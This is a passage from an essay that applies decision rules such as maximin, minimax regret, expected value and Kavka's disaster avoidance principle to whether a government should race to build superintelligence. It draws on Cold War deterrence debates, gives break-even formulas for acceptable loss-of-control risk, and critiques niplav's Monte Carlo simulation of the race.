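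## What maximin, regret and expected value recommend

A government that has settled on a value for d still has to act without knowing whether anyone can control superintelligence or what its rival will do. Philosophers and economists have proposed several rules for such choices, and people who agree about d can disagree about racing because they use different rules. Stefánsson argues in *Catastrophic Risk* that which rule a government should use may depend on how much it knows. Expected value requires numerical probabilities. A rule that the philosopher Gregory Kavka designed for the nuclear arms race requires only knowing which of two outcomes is more likely. Maximin and minimax regret use no probabilities.

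### The decision table

The rules are easiest to compare on a single table. It gives the value of each choice in three situations, on the scale where loss of control is 0 and a good outcome is 1:

| Situation | If the government races | If it holds back |
|---|---|---|
| AI is controllable and the rival builds it | 1 | d |
| AI is uncontrollable, but the rival would hold back too | 0 | 1 |
| AI is uncontrollable and the rival builds it anyway | 0 | 0 |

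If AI is controllable and the rival holds back, both choices are worth 1, so this case does not affect which is better.

The table favors racing because in it a government that races always finishes first, never provokes a war and never abuses its victory. It also treats whether AI can be controlled as a fixed fact about the technology, although Amodei and others think careful builders can improve their chances of controlling it.

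### Maximin

Under maximin, a government compares only the worst outcome of each option. If d is above 0, the worst outcome is loss of control. Racing can lead to it, and so can holding back, because a rival's runaway AI would threaten careful countries too. Both options therefore have a worst outcome of 0, and maximin ranks them equally.

Maximin favours restraint only if holding back rules out loss of control. If a government were certain that its rival would also hold back, the worst result of restraint would be 1, while the worst result of racing would still be 0. A well-policed treaty would come close to providing that certainty but would not be enough, because even a one-in-a-billion chance that the rival would secretly build an uncontrollable AI would restore the tie at 0.

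If d is negative, domination is the worst outcome. In the table only restraint can lead to it, so maximin favours racing. But a government can also race and lose. Once that possibility is included, both options can end in domination, and they tie again under maximin.

One way to break the ties is to compare the second-worst outcomes. With d at 0.3, racing has outcomes of 0, 0 and 1, while restraint has 0, 0.3 and 1, so restraint wins. If the rival were certain to build, the middle row would disappear and racing would win, because its second-worst outcome would be 1 and restraint's would be 0.3. The tie-break therefore depends on whether there is any chance that the rival holds back, and a one-in-a-million chance has the same effect as a 50% chance.

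The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out an absurd consequence of ties like these. Nobody can reduce the risk of human extinction to exactly zero, so every action has extinction as its worst case. Maximin then recommends whatever people would enjoy most if the world were about to end.

Critics more often object that maximin can demand great sacrifices to avoid a tiny risk. Suppose d is 0.01 and a hostile state is certain to build AI that stays under its control and use it to rule everyone. A government could prevent this by racing, at a one-in-a-million risk of losing control. Maximin favours submission, because the worst outcome of submitting is worth 0.01 and the worst outcome of racing is worth 0. It would favour submission at any risk above zero. Project Syndicate's *Precautionary Absurdity* (2014) similarly argues that in climate policy the precautionary principle leads people to advocate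 enormous spending against disasters whose likelihood is highly uncertain.

The precautionary principle is a looser relative of maximin. Most of its defenders want to avoid absolutism, and according to *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, they accept some trade-offs between catastrophic risks and more ordinary goods, which causes new problems for the principle. A common defence is that such rules are meant only for deep uncertainty, when nobody can assign probabilities. But *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* extends Peterson's earlier impossibility results to those cases. These results show that no rule can prioritize avoiding the worst case and also meet certain other requirements of rational choice. A government therefore can't justify maximin just by saying that nobody knows how likely AI is to escape.

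### Minimax regret

Minimax regret compares each result with the best one available in the same situation, and the shortfall is the regret. For example, if AI turns out to be controllable and the rival builds it, a government that held back gets d when it could have had 1, so its regret is 1 − d.

| Situation | Regret from racing | Regret from holding back |
|---|---|---|
| AI is controllable and the rival builds it | 0 | 1 − d |
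| AI is uncontrollable, but the rival would hold back too | 1 | 0 |
| AI is uncontrollable and the rival builds it anyway | 0 | 0 |

The largest possible regret is 1 from racing and 1 − d from holding back, so minimax regret favours restraint when d is above 0 and racing when it is below 0. If d is 0.3, the regrets are 1 for racing and 0.7 for holding back, and if d is −1, they are 1 and 2. The situation that produced the tie under maximin does not affect the choice here, because nothing the government could have done in that situation would have helped.

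Maximin reduces the choice to whether extinction is worse than domination by a rival, which is a large simplification. A government that was 99.9% sure it could control its AI, and just as sure that its rival was about to conquer it, would still have to hold back if it thought domination even slightly better than extinction.

Critics also object that the answer can depend on options nobody would choose. Suppose d is 0.3 again, and the government could also choose a crash programme with no safety work. The programme is worth 1.4 if AI is controllable, because the benefits arrive sooner, and −0.5 if AI is uncontrollable, because people suffer more before the end. The largest regret is now 1.5 for the crash programme, 1.1 for holding back and still 1 for racing. The government rejects the crash programme, but switches from restraint to racing because the programme was available. A defender might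 reply that what a government gives up does depend on what it could have had. Even so, it would be strange to change AI policy because an official had proposed a reckless option that everyone rejected.

### Expected value

Expected value weights each outcome by its probability, so its recommendation can change with the evidence. If d is 0.3 and the three situations in the table have probabilities of 70%, 10% and 20%, racing is worth 0.70 and holding back 0.31. If the probabilities are instead 40%, 40% and 20%, racing is worth 0.40 and holding back 0.52. Minimax regret favours restraint in both cases, and maximin gives a tie in both.

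Expected value also deals sensibly with tiny risks. Broome writes in *A Small Chance of Disaster* that the option most likely to turn out best may be the wrong one if it carries a small chance of a great disaster. Taking a 1% risk of extinction seriously doesn't require maximin, because in ordinary expected value a great enough loss outweighs a small probability.

The usual objection to expected value is that nobody has the numbers it requires. A government that multiplies a made-up probability by a made-up value gets a precise answer it has no reason to trust. Others object to the method even when the numbers are good. Ayres and Sandilya (1986), in *Catastrophe avoidance and risk aversion*, found that formal utility maximisation can lead to policies that fail to avoid catastrophes even when doing so would cost relatively little. They thought other theories treated risk aversion more flexibly.

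One such approach keeps the probabilities but gives extra weight to bad scenarios. In a simple version, a government squares the chance of reaching each level of value. Suppose d is 0.3 and the probabilities in the table are 45%, 30% and 25%. On ordinary expected value, racing comes out narrowly ahead, 0.45 to 0.435. With squared chances, racing is worth 0.45², or about 0.20. Restraint has a 75% chance of at least 0.3 and a 30% chance of the remaining 0.7, so it is worth 0.75² × 0.3 + 0.30² × 0.7, or about 0.23, which makes it the better option. Other weightings are possible, and reasonable people differ about how cautious to be, so a government that uses this method has to choose a level of caution on behalf of everyone its decision affects.

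Calling extinction infinitely bad does not settle the choice either, because if both options carry some chance of it, both have an expected value of minus infinity. The government could then compare only each option's chance of extinction and would have to ignore domination, however likely or terrible.

Another objection is that expected value adds up gains and losses regardless of who bears the risk. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin argued that a state practising nuclear deterrence must be able to show the people it endangers that the policy benefits them on the whole. Kavka, in *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987), considers this too strict. Governments quarantine contagious people who do not benefit from it, and they allow driving although it endangers people without cars. In his view, large enough gains to some can justify risks to others. Racing would fail Dworkin's test for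 the Kenyan who expects no vote under either superpower, since she does much better if America holds back. It could pass Kavka's only if the gains to other people outweighed her loss, and an American government is badly placed to judge that impartially.

### Nuclear war or Soviet domination

Philosophers argued about the same trade-off during the Cold War, with nuclear war in place of loss of control. Bertrand Russell and Sidney Hook debated it in *The New Leader* in 1958. Records in the Russell Archives list Hook's "Foreign Policy for Survival" from 7 April, followed in July by Russell's "Freedom to Survive" and Hook's "Bertrand Russell Retreats".

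That February, *Time*, as quoted by Christianity Today, had reported Russell's view that nuclear disarmament would probably bring Communist domination, but that this was preferable to the prospect of nuclear war. Russell had no sympathy for Soviet rule. In 1948, before the Soviet Union had the bomb, he had written in a letter that Communism must be wiped out, and he expected this to take a war. He could have changed his advice without changing his opinion of Communism, because by 1958 a war might have destroyed both sides.

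Russell later wrote that Hook thought Russian rule of the world so dreadful that human extinction would be better. That would make d negative, but this is an opponent's description of Hook's view. In a passage of his autobiography reproduced in Akiyoshi Matsushita's collection of Russell quotations, Russell also recalls his horror at hearing Eleanor Roosevelt say in a BBC discussion that she would rather have the human race destroyed than have it succumb to Communism.

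Hook (1962) described the stakes as "not free enterprise but human freedom", including the freedom to say no to tyranny. He did not expect people to regain that freedom after a defeat. He argued that a Communist government with the only nuclear weapons could order a region to hand over its resistance movement or be destroyed, and that people would obey for the same reasons they had disarmed. This is an early version of the lock-in argument and a good reason to put d well below 1.

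But Hook also called it "patently absurd" to think that anyone had to choose between war and surrender, because the balance of terror was already a third possibility and might last until both sides disarmed under proper controls. The 1958 editorial *Quick and the Dead* also rejected that simple choice and put its hope in "imaginative diplomacy". The same objection applies to the decision table, which leaves out bargaining, deterrence and slowing down while ahead. A government should reject the table's answer if it has a better option than either column. It still has to show that the option exists, and Hook's balance of terror carried its own risk of war.

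In his 1982 article "Missiles and Morals", the philosopher Douglas Lackey argued that maximin favours unilateral nuclear disarmament. Disarmament has the less bad worst case, because a country without nuclear weapons can suffer a nuclear attack but cannot fight a two-sided nuclear war, which would kill far more people.

This part of Lackey's argument does not apply to AI. A country that gives up its weapons can no longer take part in a missile exchange, but a country that stops building AI while others continue is still exposed to the worst outcome. Maximin can therefore favour unilateral disarmament while ranking unilateral restraint on AI equal to continuing to build.

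Lackey's expected-value argument carries over better. In *Immoral Risks*, Lackey recalls concluding that deterrence was better than disarmament only if a two-sided war under deterrence was more than fifteen times less likely than a one-sided attack on a disarmed country. If disarmament carried a 15% chance of attack, for instance, deterrence would have to carry less than a 1% chance of two-sided war. He did not believe the difference was that large. On a scale where two-sided war is 0 and peace is 1, his ratio makes a one-sided attack worth about 0.93. Someone who feared Soviet rule as well as Soviet missiles would consider disarming worse, and so would need a smaller difference to prefer deterrence.

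Kavka and the political theorist Russell Hardin replied to Lackey in 1983. Hardin contrasted unilateral disarmament with mutual disarmament. Mutual disarmament corresponds to joint restraint in AI and avoids much of the danger of being left behind. Kavka's own work explains his doubts about disarming alone. He imagines a superpower that sees the threat of retaliation as its only reliable protection against nuclear attack, or against blackmail that would end in its rival dominating the world. A comparison that counts only missile attacks leaves out the blackmail. Lackey answered both critics in *Disarmament Revisited* (1983).

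McMahan (1986), in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, states Russell's side most carefully. He argues that nuclear war would be worse than Soviet domination for Americans, their allies, people in neutral countries and the Soviets themselves. It would also be worse for future generations, because he thinks it matters far more that they exist than that they are free. This ranking seems to have been common even among college students in English-speaking democracies. According to Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *The Ethics of the Bomb*, most students in one course thought all-out nuclear war would be worse than Soviet domination for most people in the world.

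McMahan has a good answer to people who say they would rather die than live under the Soviets. Someone who feels that way can still choose death after a Soviet victory, but someone who would rather live cannot choose to survive a nuclear war. Acting on the view that freedom matters more than life therefore overrides the choices of everyone who disagrees. McMahan's answer applies equally to AI that kills everyone. It is weaker if a regime could use AI surveillance to prevent even suicide, or if the regime's victims were future people whom nobody could consult.

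McMahan uses his own rule to turn this ranking into a policy. It favours a policy that makes a very bad outcome less likely, even if a significantly less bad outcome becomes more likely. The increase must not be significantly greater than the reduction, and the policy must have no other bad effects that outweigh the benefit. He thinks disarmament combined with non-nuclear defence passes this test. He claims only that it is better than the deterrence of his time, and leaves open whether a minimal nuclear arsenal would be better still.

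The hypothetical case of the United States about to build superintelligence is less clear. In the version where China is equally likely to lose control, holding back cuts the risk of loss of control from 10% to 2% and raises the risk of Chinese domination from zero to 18%. The 18-point increase is more than twice the 8-point reduction, so McMahan's condition probably fails. That does not show that racing is better, because the condition is only one sufficient reason for preferring a policy and there may be others. McMahan adds that the more important it is to prevent the worse outcome, the larger the increase we should accept in the risk of the other. With d at 0.9, even an 18-point increase would be worth accepting.

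He also admits that disarmament can't reduce the risk of nuclear war by much if the risk is already low, so he spends several pages arguing that deterrence was dangerous. He cites false alarms and each side's fear that the other would make a decisive technological discovery first. People who oppose an AI race likewise have to show that the risk of losing control is substantial, because restraint can't reduce a small risk by much.

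### Kavka's disaster avoidance principle

In a 1980 article, Kavka described a superpower choosing between deterrence and disarmament. Deterrence carried a smaller risk of a worse disaster, nuclear war, while disarmament carried a greater risk of a lesser one, domination by the rival. He thought neither maximin nor expected utility could plausibly be applied here, and he proposed a disaster avoidance principle, under which the government should choose the option with the lowest probability of any disaster. He concluded that nuclear deterrence was permissible on utilitarian grounds.

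Applied to the same American example, the principle favours racing. The total risk of disaster is 10% if the United States goes ahead and 20% if it holds back. The answer would be the same if domination were nearly as bad as extinction or only a tenth as bad, so it matters a great deal when the principle applies. The reasoning behind it is sound only under these conditions:

1. The government has no reliable figures for the probabilities and values, but it can rank them. In particular, it knows which option is less likely to end in disaster.
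2. Both disasters are truly unacceptable.
3. The graver disaster is not vastly worse than the lesser one.
4. The outcomes that are not disasters differ little in value compared with the disasters.
5. The risks are large enough to be worth worrying about.
6. The government is making a single choice, and not one of a long series.

AI easily meets the condition about missing figures, and few people who take both dangers seriously would call either negligible. Ranking the two options is much harder. Kavka could look back on more than thirty years of deterrence without nuclear war, but there is no comparable record for superintelligence, and race advocates and their opponents disagree largely about which choice is more likely to end in disaster. If Rendall and colleagues are right that China is not racing, holding back may carry the smaller total risk, and the same principle would favour restraint.

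Whether the disasters are unacceptable and comparable depends on the kind of domination. A permanent totalitarian regime qualifies on most views, but having to accept a stronger power's terms while keeping one's own government does not. Someone who puts d at 0.9 would also not consider domination comparable with extinction, since domination would lose only a tenth as much. In the American example, expected value and Kavka's principle both favour racing as long as d is below about 0.56. Above that, the principle still favours racing, even though holding back has the higher expected value.

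A race is also a series of choices, one for each new generation of AI, and small risks add up. Ten generations with a 2% risk each carry an 18% risk in total. A government can also hold back now and race later if its rival turns out to be racing, whereas a country that has dismantled its arsenal can rebuild it only at great expense. The condition about other outcomes is doubtful too, because an American victory that ends American democracy is worth far less than a world in which nobody builds superintelligence.

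Kavka's principle therefore supports racing less strongly than it supported deterrence. It fits best in the case race advocates describe, where the rival will certainly build advanced AI, the rival's rule would be permanent and terrible, and the decision cannot wait.

### Bostrom's rule

Bostrom's rule is to maximise the probability of an acceptable outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He defines an existential catastrophe as human extinction or anything else that permanently and drastically destroys humanity's potential for a good future. A global tyranny that nobody could overthrow would qualify even if everyone survived. Under this rule, rival domination and loss of control may therefore be equally bad, because neither is an acceptable outcome.

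When it does, the rule gives the same answer as expected value with d set to 0. In the decision table, only racing is acceptable if AI is controllable and the rival builds it, and only holding back is acceptable if AI is uncontrollable and the rival would hold back too. The government should race if it thinks the first case is more likely than the second. In the American example, racing has a 90% chance of an acceptable outcome and holding back has an 80% chance.

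But only permanent domination counts as an existential catastrophe. Suppose one in three Chinese victories would lead to permanent tyranny and the others would eventually give way to something better. Holding back would then carry a 2% risk of loss of control and a 6% risk of permanent tyranny. The 8% total is less than the 10% risk from racing, so the government should hold back. If more than about 44% of victories would lead to permanent tyranny, it should race. Under this rule, evidence about whether the tyranny would be permanent matters more than any estimate of how cruel it would be.

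Critics can object that the rule draws too sharp a line. It treats both a comfortable but stagnant dictatorship and the death of everyone as unacceptable, though hardly anyone would be indifferent between them, and it treats a brutal occupation that lasts a century as acceptable. Bostrom offers the rule as a rough guide for people concerned with the whole future, not as a principle that always holds. It is useful when the chance of a catastrophe differs greatly between options, but much less useful for this choice, because the two options mostly differ in which catastrophe they make more likely.

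### Choosing with a range of probabilities

A government that can't justify a single probability may still be able to justify a range. Suppose d is 0.3, the rival has a 50% chance of holding back if the government does, and expert estimates of the chance that AI is uncontrollable range from 10% to 60%. The calculation includes the case where AI is controllable and the rival holds back, which is worth 1 either way.

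| Chance that AI is uncontrollable | Expected value of racing | Expected value of holding back |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.635 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.56 |

Racing is better at the low end of the range and holding back is better at the high end. A cautious government could choose the option whose lowest expected value is highest, which is holding back (0.56, against 0.40 for racing). This rule resembles maximin, but it compares the worst expected values instead of the worst outcomes, so evidence can change the choice. If research narrowed the range to between 10% and 30%, racing would have the higher expected value throughout, and even the cautious government would race.

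Critics object that looking only at the low end is too pessimistic, since racing gains far more at 10% than it loses at 60%. A government could give some weight to each end. With equal weights, racing scores 0.65 and holding back about 0.60. Holding back wins only if the pessimistic end gets more than about 62% of the weight, and the evidence doesn't determine what that weight should be. Another approach treats either choice as reasonable whenever the range supports both. This reflects the uncertainty but gives a government no guidance in the cases where it wanted some.

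All these methods depend on who sets the range of probabilities. An opponent of racing can usually find a forecaster who puts the risk at 90%, and a supporter can find one who puts it near zero. If a government allowed every probability from 0 to 100% for both AI escaping and the rival building it, the lowest expected value of each option would be 0, because the range would include the case where both are certain. The cautious rule would then produce a tie, as maximin does.

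## How much added risk would justify racing: the break-even calculation

Under expected value, the choice between racing and restraint depends on how much racing raises the risk of loss of control and how much it lowers the risk of rival domination. Once a government has settled on d, it can calculate how much extra risk of losing control it should accept for each percentage point of domination risk it avoids.

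### The condition for racing

Leaving war aside for the moment, either choice can end in loss of control, in rival domination or in a good outcome. Call the chance of loss of control L and the chance of domination D, so that the chance of a good outcome is 1 − L − D. Loss of control is worth 0, domination d and a good outcome 1, so the expected value of either choice is

(1 − L − D) + dD = 1 − L − (1 − d)D

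Each point of loss-of-control risk therefore costs a full point of expected value, while each point of domination risk costs only 1 − d of a point. Racing has the higher expected value when

added risk of loss of control < (1 − d) × reduction in the risk of domination

If racing cuts the chance of rival domination from 40% to 15%, for example, the reduction is 25 percentage points. The table shows how much loss-of-control risk racing could add before it became the worse choice.

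| Value of d | Added risk that racing can justify |
|---|---|
| −1 (domination is much worse than loss of control) | 50 points |
| 0 (the two are equally bad) | 25 points |
| 0.6 | 10 points |
| 0.9 (domination is a tenth as bad) | 2.5 points |

Two governments that agree on every probability could still differ tenfold in the risk they should accept if one sets d at 0 and the other at 0.9.

Whether racing is justified depends on how much it adds to the risk of losing control, however high that risk already is. Suppose two officials both put d at 0.6 and think racing would cut the chance of domination from 40% to 15%. The pessimist expects a 55% chance of losing control if the country holds back and 60% if it races. The optimist expects 1% and 12%. Racing adds 5 points of risk for the pessimist, who should want to race, and 11 points for the optimist, who should want to hold back, even though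 the pessimist thinks racing is five times as dangerous as the optimist does. A high estimate of the risk supports restraint only if restraint would lower it, and public arguments about a single "probability of doom" usually leave that out.

For given probabilities, the condition also determines the value of d at which the choice flips. That value is 1 minus the ratio of the added risk of loss of control to the reduction in the risk of domination. In Katzke and Futerman's example, with China equally likely to lose control, this is 1 − 8/18, the familiar threshold of 0.56.

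The same calculation applies to smaller steps than a moratorium. One contributor to *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win*, an online discussion, thinks people very rarely face a choice between American and Chinese AGI. More often, they choose between China reaching AGI six to twelve months after the United States and three to six months after. A policy that narrows the gap this slightly raises the risk of domination only a little, so a small safety benefit is enough to justify it. Astral Codex Ten estimates that America's advantage in computing power amounts to a lead of one to two years, and that the usual safety rules would barely reduce it. If such rules raised the risk of domination by half a point and d were 0.6, they would be justified if they cut the risk of losing control by more than 0.2 points. Someone can therefore prefer racing to a moratorium and still support these rules.

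The level of risk does matter indirectly. A rival cannot dominate anyone with an AI that has escaped its control, so if superintelligence would escape 95% of the time whoever built it, the chance of domination could not exceed 5%, and racing could reduce it by at most 5 percentage points. To account for this, the calculation has to begin a step earlier, with the chance that the rival builds superintelligence and the chance that it keeps control.

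### The break-even risk

Four probabilities are enough:

- r is the chance of loss of control if the government races.
- w is the chance that the government wins the race, provided nobody loses control.
- b is the chance that the rival builds superintelligence if the government holds back.
- q is the chance that the rival then loses control of it.

If the government races, it gets 0 with probability r. Otherwise, it has probability w of winning, and a win is worth 1. If it loses, a rival dominates it, and that outcome is worth d. The expected value of racing is (1 − r)[w + (1 − w)d].

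If it holds back, there is a 1 − b chance that nobody builds superintelligence, which is worth 1. There is also a b(1 − q) chance that the rival builds it, keeps control and dominates. The expected value of holding back is (1 − b) + b(1 − q)d. Setting the two equal and solving for r gives the break-even risk:

r* = 1 − [(1 − b) + b(1 − q)d] / [w + (1 − w)d]

For a government with an 80% chance of winning (w = 0.8) that puts d at 0.5 and thinks its rival has a 10% chance of losing control (q = 0.1), racing would be worth 0.9 if it carried no risk of losing control. If the rival is certain to build, holding back is worth 0.45, so the break-even risk r* is 50%. If the rival has a 50% chance of building, holding back is worth 0.725 and r* is about 19%. If that chance is 20%, holding back is worth 0.89 and r* is about 1%.

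How much risk a government should accept depends on what it expects its rival to do. With the same fears about the rival's rule, it should accept about a 50% risk to human survival in one case and almost none in another. Hunter Ash, a race advocate quoted in the post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, argues that deterrence fails "unless your P(doom) is well north of 50%". That threshold is about right if the rival is sure to build, but far too high if the rival might not. The post argues that the threshold changes again once the rival is also choosing, and Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find the same for two competing firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*.

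The break-even risk r* is the total risk of racing, so it includes the risk the world would run anyway. When the rival is certain to build, holding back carries a 10% risk of loss of control. A break-even risk of 50% therefore means racing is justified only if it adds less than 40 percentage points. The general condition gives the same figure, since racing cuts the chance of domination from 90% to 10%, and half of that 80-point reduction is 40.

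### What the formula takes for granted

The result holds only under these assumptions:

1. The risk of losing control in a race is the same whoever wins.
2. A rival that finishes first and keeps control always dominates.
3. The government's own victory is worth as much as a world in which nobody builds superintelligence.
4. A government that races always faces a rival that races too.
5. The government cannot change b, for instance by negotiating.
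6. Neither choice leads to war.

Assuming that a successful rival always dominates may overstate the case for racing. If half of all Chinese victories led to domination worth 0.5 and the other half did no lasting harm, a Chinese victory would be worth 0.75 on average. With the rival certain to build, r* would fall from 50% to 29%. Expected-value reasoning allows this averaging. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes about a similar model that a single probability of a very good or very bad outcome can always be found that gives the same conclusions as a more graded set of outcomes.

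Giving the government's own victory a value of 1 also helps the case for racing. Victory could lead to tyranny at home, and it might not last. *'Winning' AI Arms Races* asks race advocates what a country would do after reaching AGI a year or two ahead of China. If it stood by, China would catch up, and the world would still run the risks of a Chinese project. If victory were worth 0.9 for either reason, r* would be 45% if the rival were certain to build and 12% if the rival were as likely as not to build. At b = 0.2, r* would be below zero, so holding back would be better even if the race carried no risk of losing control.

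The assumption that racing always brings in a competitor, by contrast, lowers r*. A government with a 20% chance of losing creates a danger of domination if it races against a rival who would otherwise have stayed out. That is why r* is so close to zero when b is 0.2. If the government could race without provoking anyone and were sure to win, r* would be 11% at b = 0.2 and 55% at b = 1. An advocate of racing who thinks China is unlikely to build therefore has to show that an American race would not prompt China to do so.

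### Varying d and q

The next table keeps w at 0.8 and q at 0.1 and changes how bad domination is.

| Value of d | r* if the rival is certain to build | r* if b = 0.5 | r* if b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 38% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 69% | 26% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 19% | 1% |
| 0.9 | 17% | 8% | 2% |

When the rival is likely to build, the worse a government thinks domination would be, the more risk it should accept to prevent it. When the rival is unlikely to build, the government's view of domination (d) hardly matters, and a milder view makes racing slightly more attractive, because racing then does little to prevent domination and exposes the government to losing a race. With these figures, the effect of d reverses when the probability that the rival builds (b) is about 0.22.

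*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a similar effect. Its model assumes that defeat by a rival is as bad as nuclear war or a takeover by misaligned AI, so d is 0. The paper acknowledges that this is probably unrealistic, because states would likely rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. It says a more realistic assumption could make racing somewhat more tempting, particularly when the risk of catastrophe is low, because a state that raced and lost would have less to fear.

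Other modellers start from a much higher d. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) assigns a value of 1 to winning safely, 1 − W to losing safely and −C to loss of control. W is the winner's advantage, between 0 and 1, and C can be more than 1. On the scale used here, d is then (1 − W + C) / (1 + C), so if C is above 1, d is above 0.5 even when the winner takes everything (W = 1). If the rival is certain to build and the other inputs are unchanged, a government would accept any risk short of certainty when d is 0, but no more than 50% when d is 0.5 or more.

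The rival's carelessness has a more surprising effect. Here w is 0.8, d is 0.5, and the added risk is r* minus the risk the world would face if the government held back.

| Rival's chance of losing control (q) | r* if the rival is certain to build | Added risk | r* if b = 0.5 | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 44% | 44 points | 17% | 17 points |
| 10% | 50% | 40 points | 19% | 14 points |
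| 30% | 61% | 31 points | 25% | 10 points |
| 50% | 72% | 22 points | 31% | 6 points |

If the rival is more reckless, racing can be worth a higher total risk of losing control, because not racing is more dangerous too. But it is worth less added risk, because a rival that is likely to lose control of its AI is less likely to dominate anyone, so racing prevents less domination. Anyone who argues for racing because China would be careless should therefore want the American project to be much more careful than China's.

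People who fear a Chinese victory do not always say which of these two inputs worries them. One participant in *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win* attributes perhaps two-fifths of the harm to a higher risk of AI takeover and three-fifths to a worse future without a takeover. Another complains that the same people give different reasons to different audiences. The reasons matter because they call for different policies. Giving China safety research would lower q, which makes restraint more attractive to anyone with a positive d. It would make restraint less attractive to someone who considers Chinese rule worse than extinction, because China would be more likely to keep control of its AI.

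But q matters much less than b, which is also what race advocates and their critics disagree about most. *China won't win the AI race* argues that Beijing may be more willing than Washington to slow down, which would lower b. One of its readers summarises the argument that racing is justified when nobody can coordinate, calls it "sloppy", and says it requires choosing the parameters "somewhat carefully". In the tables, the argument holds only if b is close to 1.

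### When nothing seems left to lose

With d at 0 and b at 1, the formula gives a break-even risk of 100%. The rival will certainly build, and the result will be either loss of control or domination, each worth 0, which makes holding back worth 0. A race with even a 1% chance of staying under control is worth more, so a government in that position would run a 99% risk of human extinction.

Small changes to the inputs lower r* only a little. If d is 0 but there is a one-in-ten chance that the rival holds back, r* is 88%. If the rival is certain to build but d is 0.1, r* is 89%. With d at −0.5, racing would be better even if loss of control were certain, because extinction would be worth 0 and holding back −0.45. Anyone who finds these results monstrous has a reason to doubt the inputs, since the results follow from them. Few people who say domination would be as bad as extinction would run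 a 99% risk of extinction to avoid it.

The break-even risk can be high even without such a low d. Many people think the difficulty of alignment depends mainly on the technology, so that any builder would run about the same risk. If so, q equals r. If the rival is also certain to build, racing is worth (1 − r)[w + (1 − w)d] and holding back is worth (1 − r)d. For any d below 1, racing is then worth more at every risk short of certainty, because it improves the government's position in the cases where AI stays under control and changes nothing in the others. One participant in an online exchange made this argument about a 95% risk of doom, saying that it does not matter who built the AI if it destroys everyone, but that in the remaining 5% of cases it matters a great deal which country was first.

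His opponent thought a 95% risk was obviously enough reason not to build, and objected that the government could try to stop China without building anything itself. That objection concerns b, the chance of stopping the rival, and when the risk is this high even a small b favors holding back. With r and q at 95%, w at 0.8 and d at 0.5, racing is worth 0.045 and holding back 0.025. If there were even a 3% chance of persuading the rival to stop, holding back would be worth about 0.054. The first participant replied that, short of nuclear war, the United States could do little except seek international coordination. But coordination would need only about a 2% chance of success to make holding back as good as racing.

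The advantage of racing at equal risk also disappears quickly as b falls. If w and d stay the same and q still equals r, the break-even risk drops from 78% when b is 0.9 to 23% when b is 0.5.

### Adding the risk of war

War needs its own probability and its own value. If m is the value of a great-power war on the same scale, including whatever happens to AI afterwards, racing is better when

added risk of loss of control < (1 − d) × reduction in the risk of domination − (1 − m) × added risk of war

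Suppose a nuclear war that most people survived would be worth 0.3, and that racing raises the chance of one from 2% to 12%. This reduces the added loss-of-control risk that racing can justify by 7 points. In the example where racing cuts the chance of domination from 40% to 15%, the justifiable added risk falls from 25 points to 18 at d = 0, from 10 to 3 at d = 0.6, and from 2.5 to −4.5 at d = 0.9. In the last case, racing would be worthwhile only if it made loss of control less likely.

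If racing brings a chance h of war before anyone finishes, and holding back brings none, the break-even formula becomes

r* = 1 − [(1 − b) + b(1 − q)d − hm] / {(1 − h)[w + (1 − w)d]}

With the original inputs, a 10% chance of such a war lowers r* from 50% to 48% when the rival is certain to build, from 19% to 14% when b is 0.5, and from 1% to below zero when b is 0.2. The chance of war therefore counts most against racing when the rival might not build.

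Only the difference in war risk between racing and restraint matters. If the government would enforce a moratorium by bombing data centres, restraint could carry the higher risk of war, and the war-risk term would favour racing. The calculation also compares the government's own prospects with and without a race, not its prospects against its rival's. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* points out that an arms race can leave both sides worse off even if one gains power over the other.

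### niplav's simulation

In July 2024 a pseudonymous writer, niplav, published a calculation of this kind that gave each uncertain input a range instead of a single number. It used the Monte Carlo method, in which a computer draws a random value for each input, calculates the result, and averages the results over many thousands of repetitions. The inputs were mostly niplav's own guesses. On the calculation's scale of value, extinction is worth 0 and AI built without time pressure by a single international consortium is worth 1.

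| Who builds transformative AI first | Chance of existential catastrophe | Value if there is none |
|---|---|---|
| The United States, in a race | 10% | 0.95 |
| China, in a race | 20% | 0.80 |
| China, after the United States holds back | 15% | 0.85 |
| An international consortium | 2% | 1 |

In the simulation, China started about a year behind. niplav valued a Chinese future highly because extinction is much worse, because most governments would probably waste much of humanity's long-term potential, and because American officials might also seize power for themselves. The simulation included a wide range of values around that estimate, including some for futures worse than extinction.

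Racing had an average value of 0.754 and not racing 0.722, the opposite of what niplav had expected. In a further version, the United States gave up the race and tried to persuade China to join the consortium. This was worth 0.748 with a 10% chance of success and 0.774 with a 20% chance. niplav concluded that advocating an international project beats racing if it has at least a 20% chance of succeeding. But niplav reported only those two chances, and linear interpolation between them puts the break-even point at about 12%.

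The general condition explains why niplav found racing better. niplav's published averages imply that the United States wins about 53% of races, which makes the overall risk of catastrophe in a race about 15%, the same as if China built alone. Racing added no risk of losing control, so any reduction in the chance of Chinese domination was enough to make it better. The margin was narrow because niplav rated the Chinese future almost as highly as the American one. If the risk in an American-won race were above about 16% instead of 10%, and nothing else changed, holding back would be better.

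### Criticism of the simulation

A reader who had built a similar model objected that niplav treats China as certain to build transformative AI first if the United States holds back (b = 1 in the formula). The reader thought each side's speed affects the other's, so an American slowdown would have a good chance of slowing China too. This criticism is strong because the margin is so small. If a world in which neither country builds is worth as much as the consortium's, a 12% chance that China also holds back is enough to reverse niplav's result. The reader's own model found racing harmful unless given contorted inputs, though the reader admitted that it might contain unfair assumptions too.

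niplav agreed that the point was a good one but did not know how to model it. The United States might slow down and still have a better than even chance of finishing first, or might brake in a way that made China brake as well, and the simulation had room for neither.

The same reader also doubted the risk figures, arguing that a race is so bad for safety that an unhurried Chinese project would probably be safer than a hurried American one. niplav replied that the published figures were meant to represent a typical reader. niplav's own estimate of the risk of doom was about 60%, mostly in race scenarios, and about 45% if there was no race. With those figures in the simulation, and China still certain to build, racing is worth about 0.35 and holding back about 0.47. The model then favours restraint because of the 15 points of risk that racing adds, rather than the high total.

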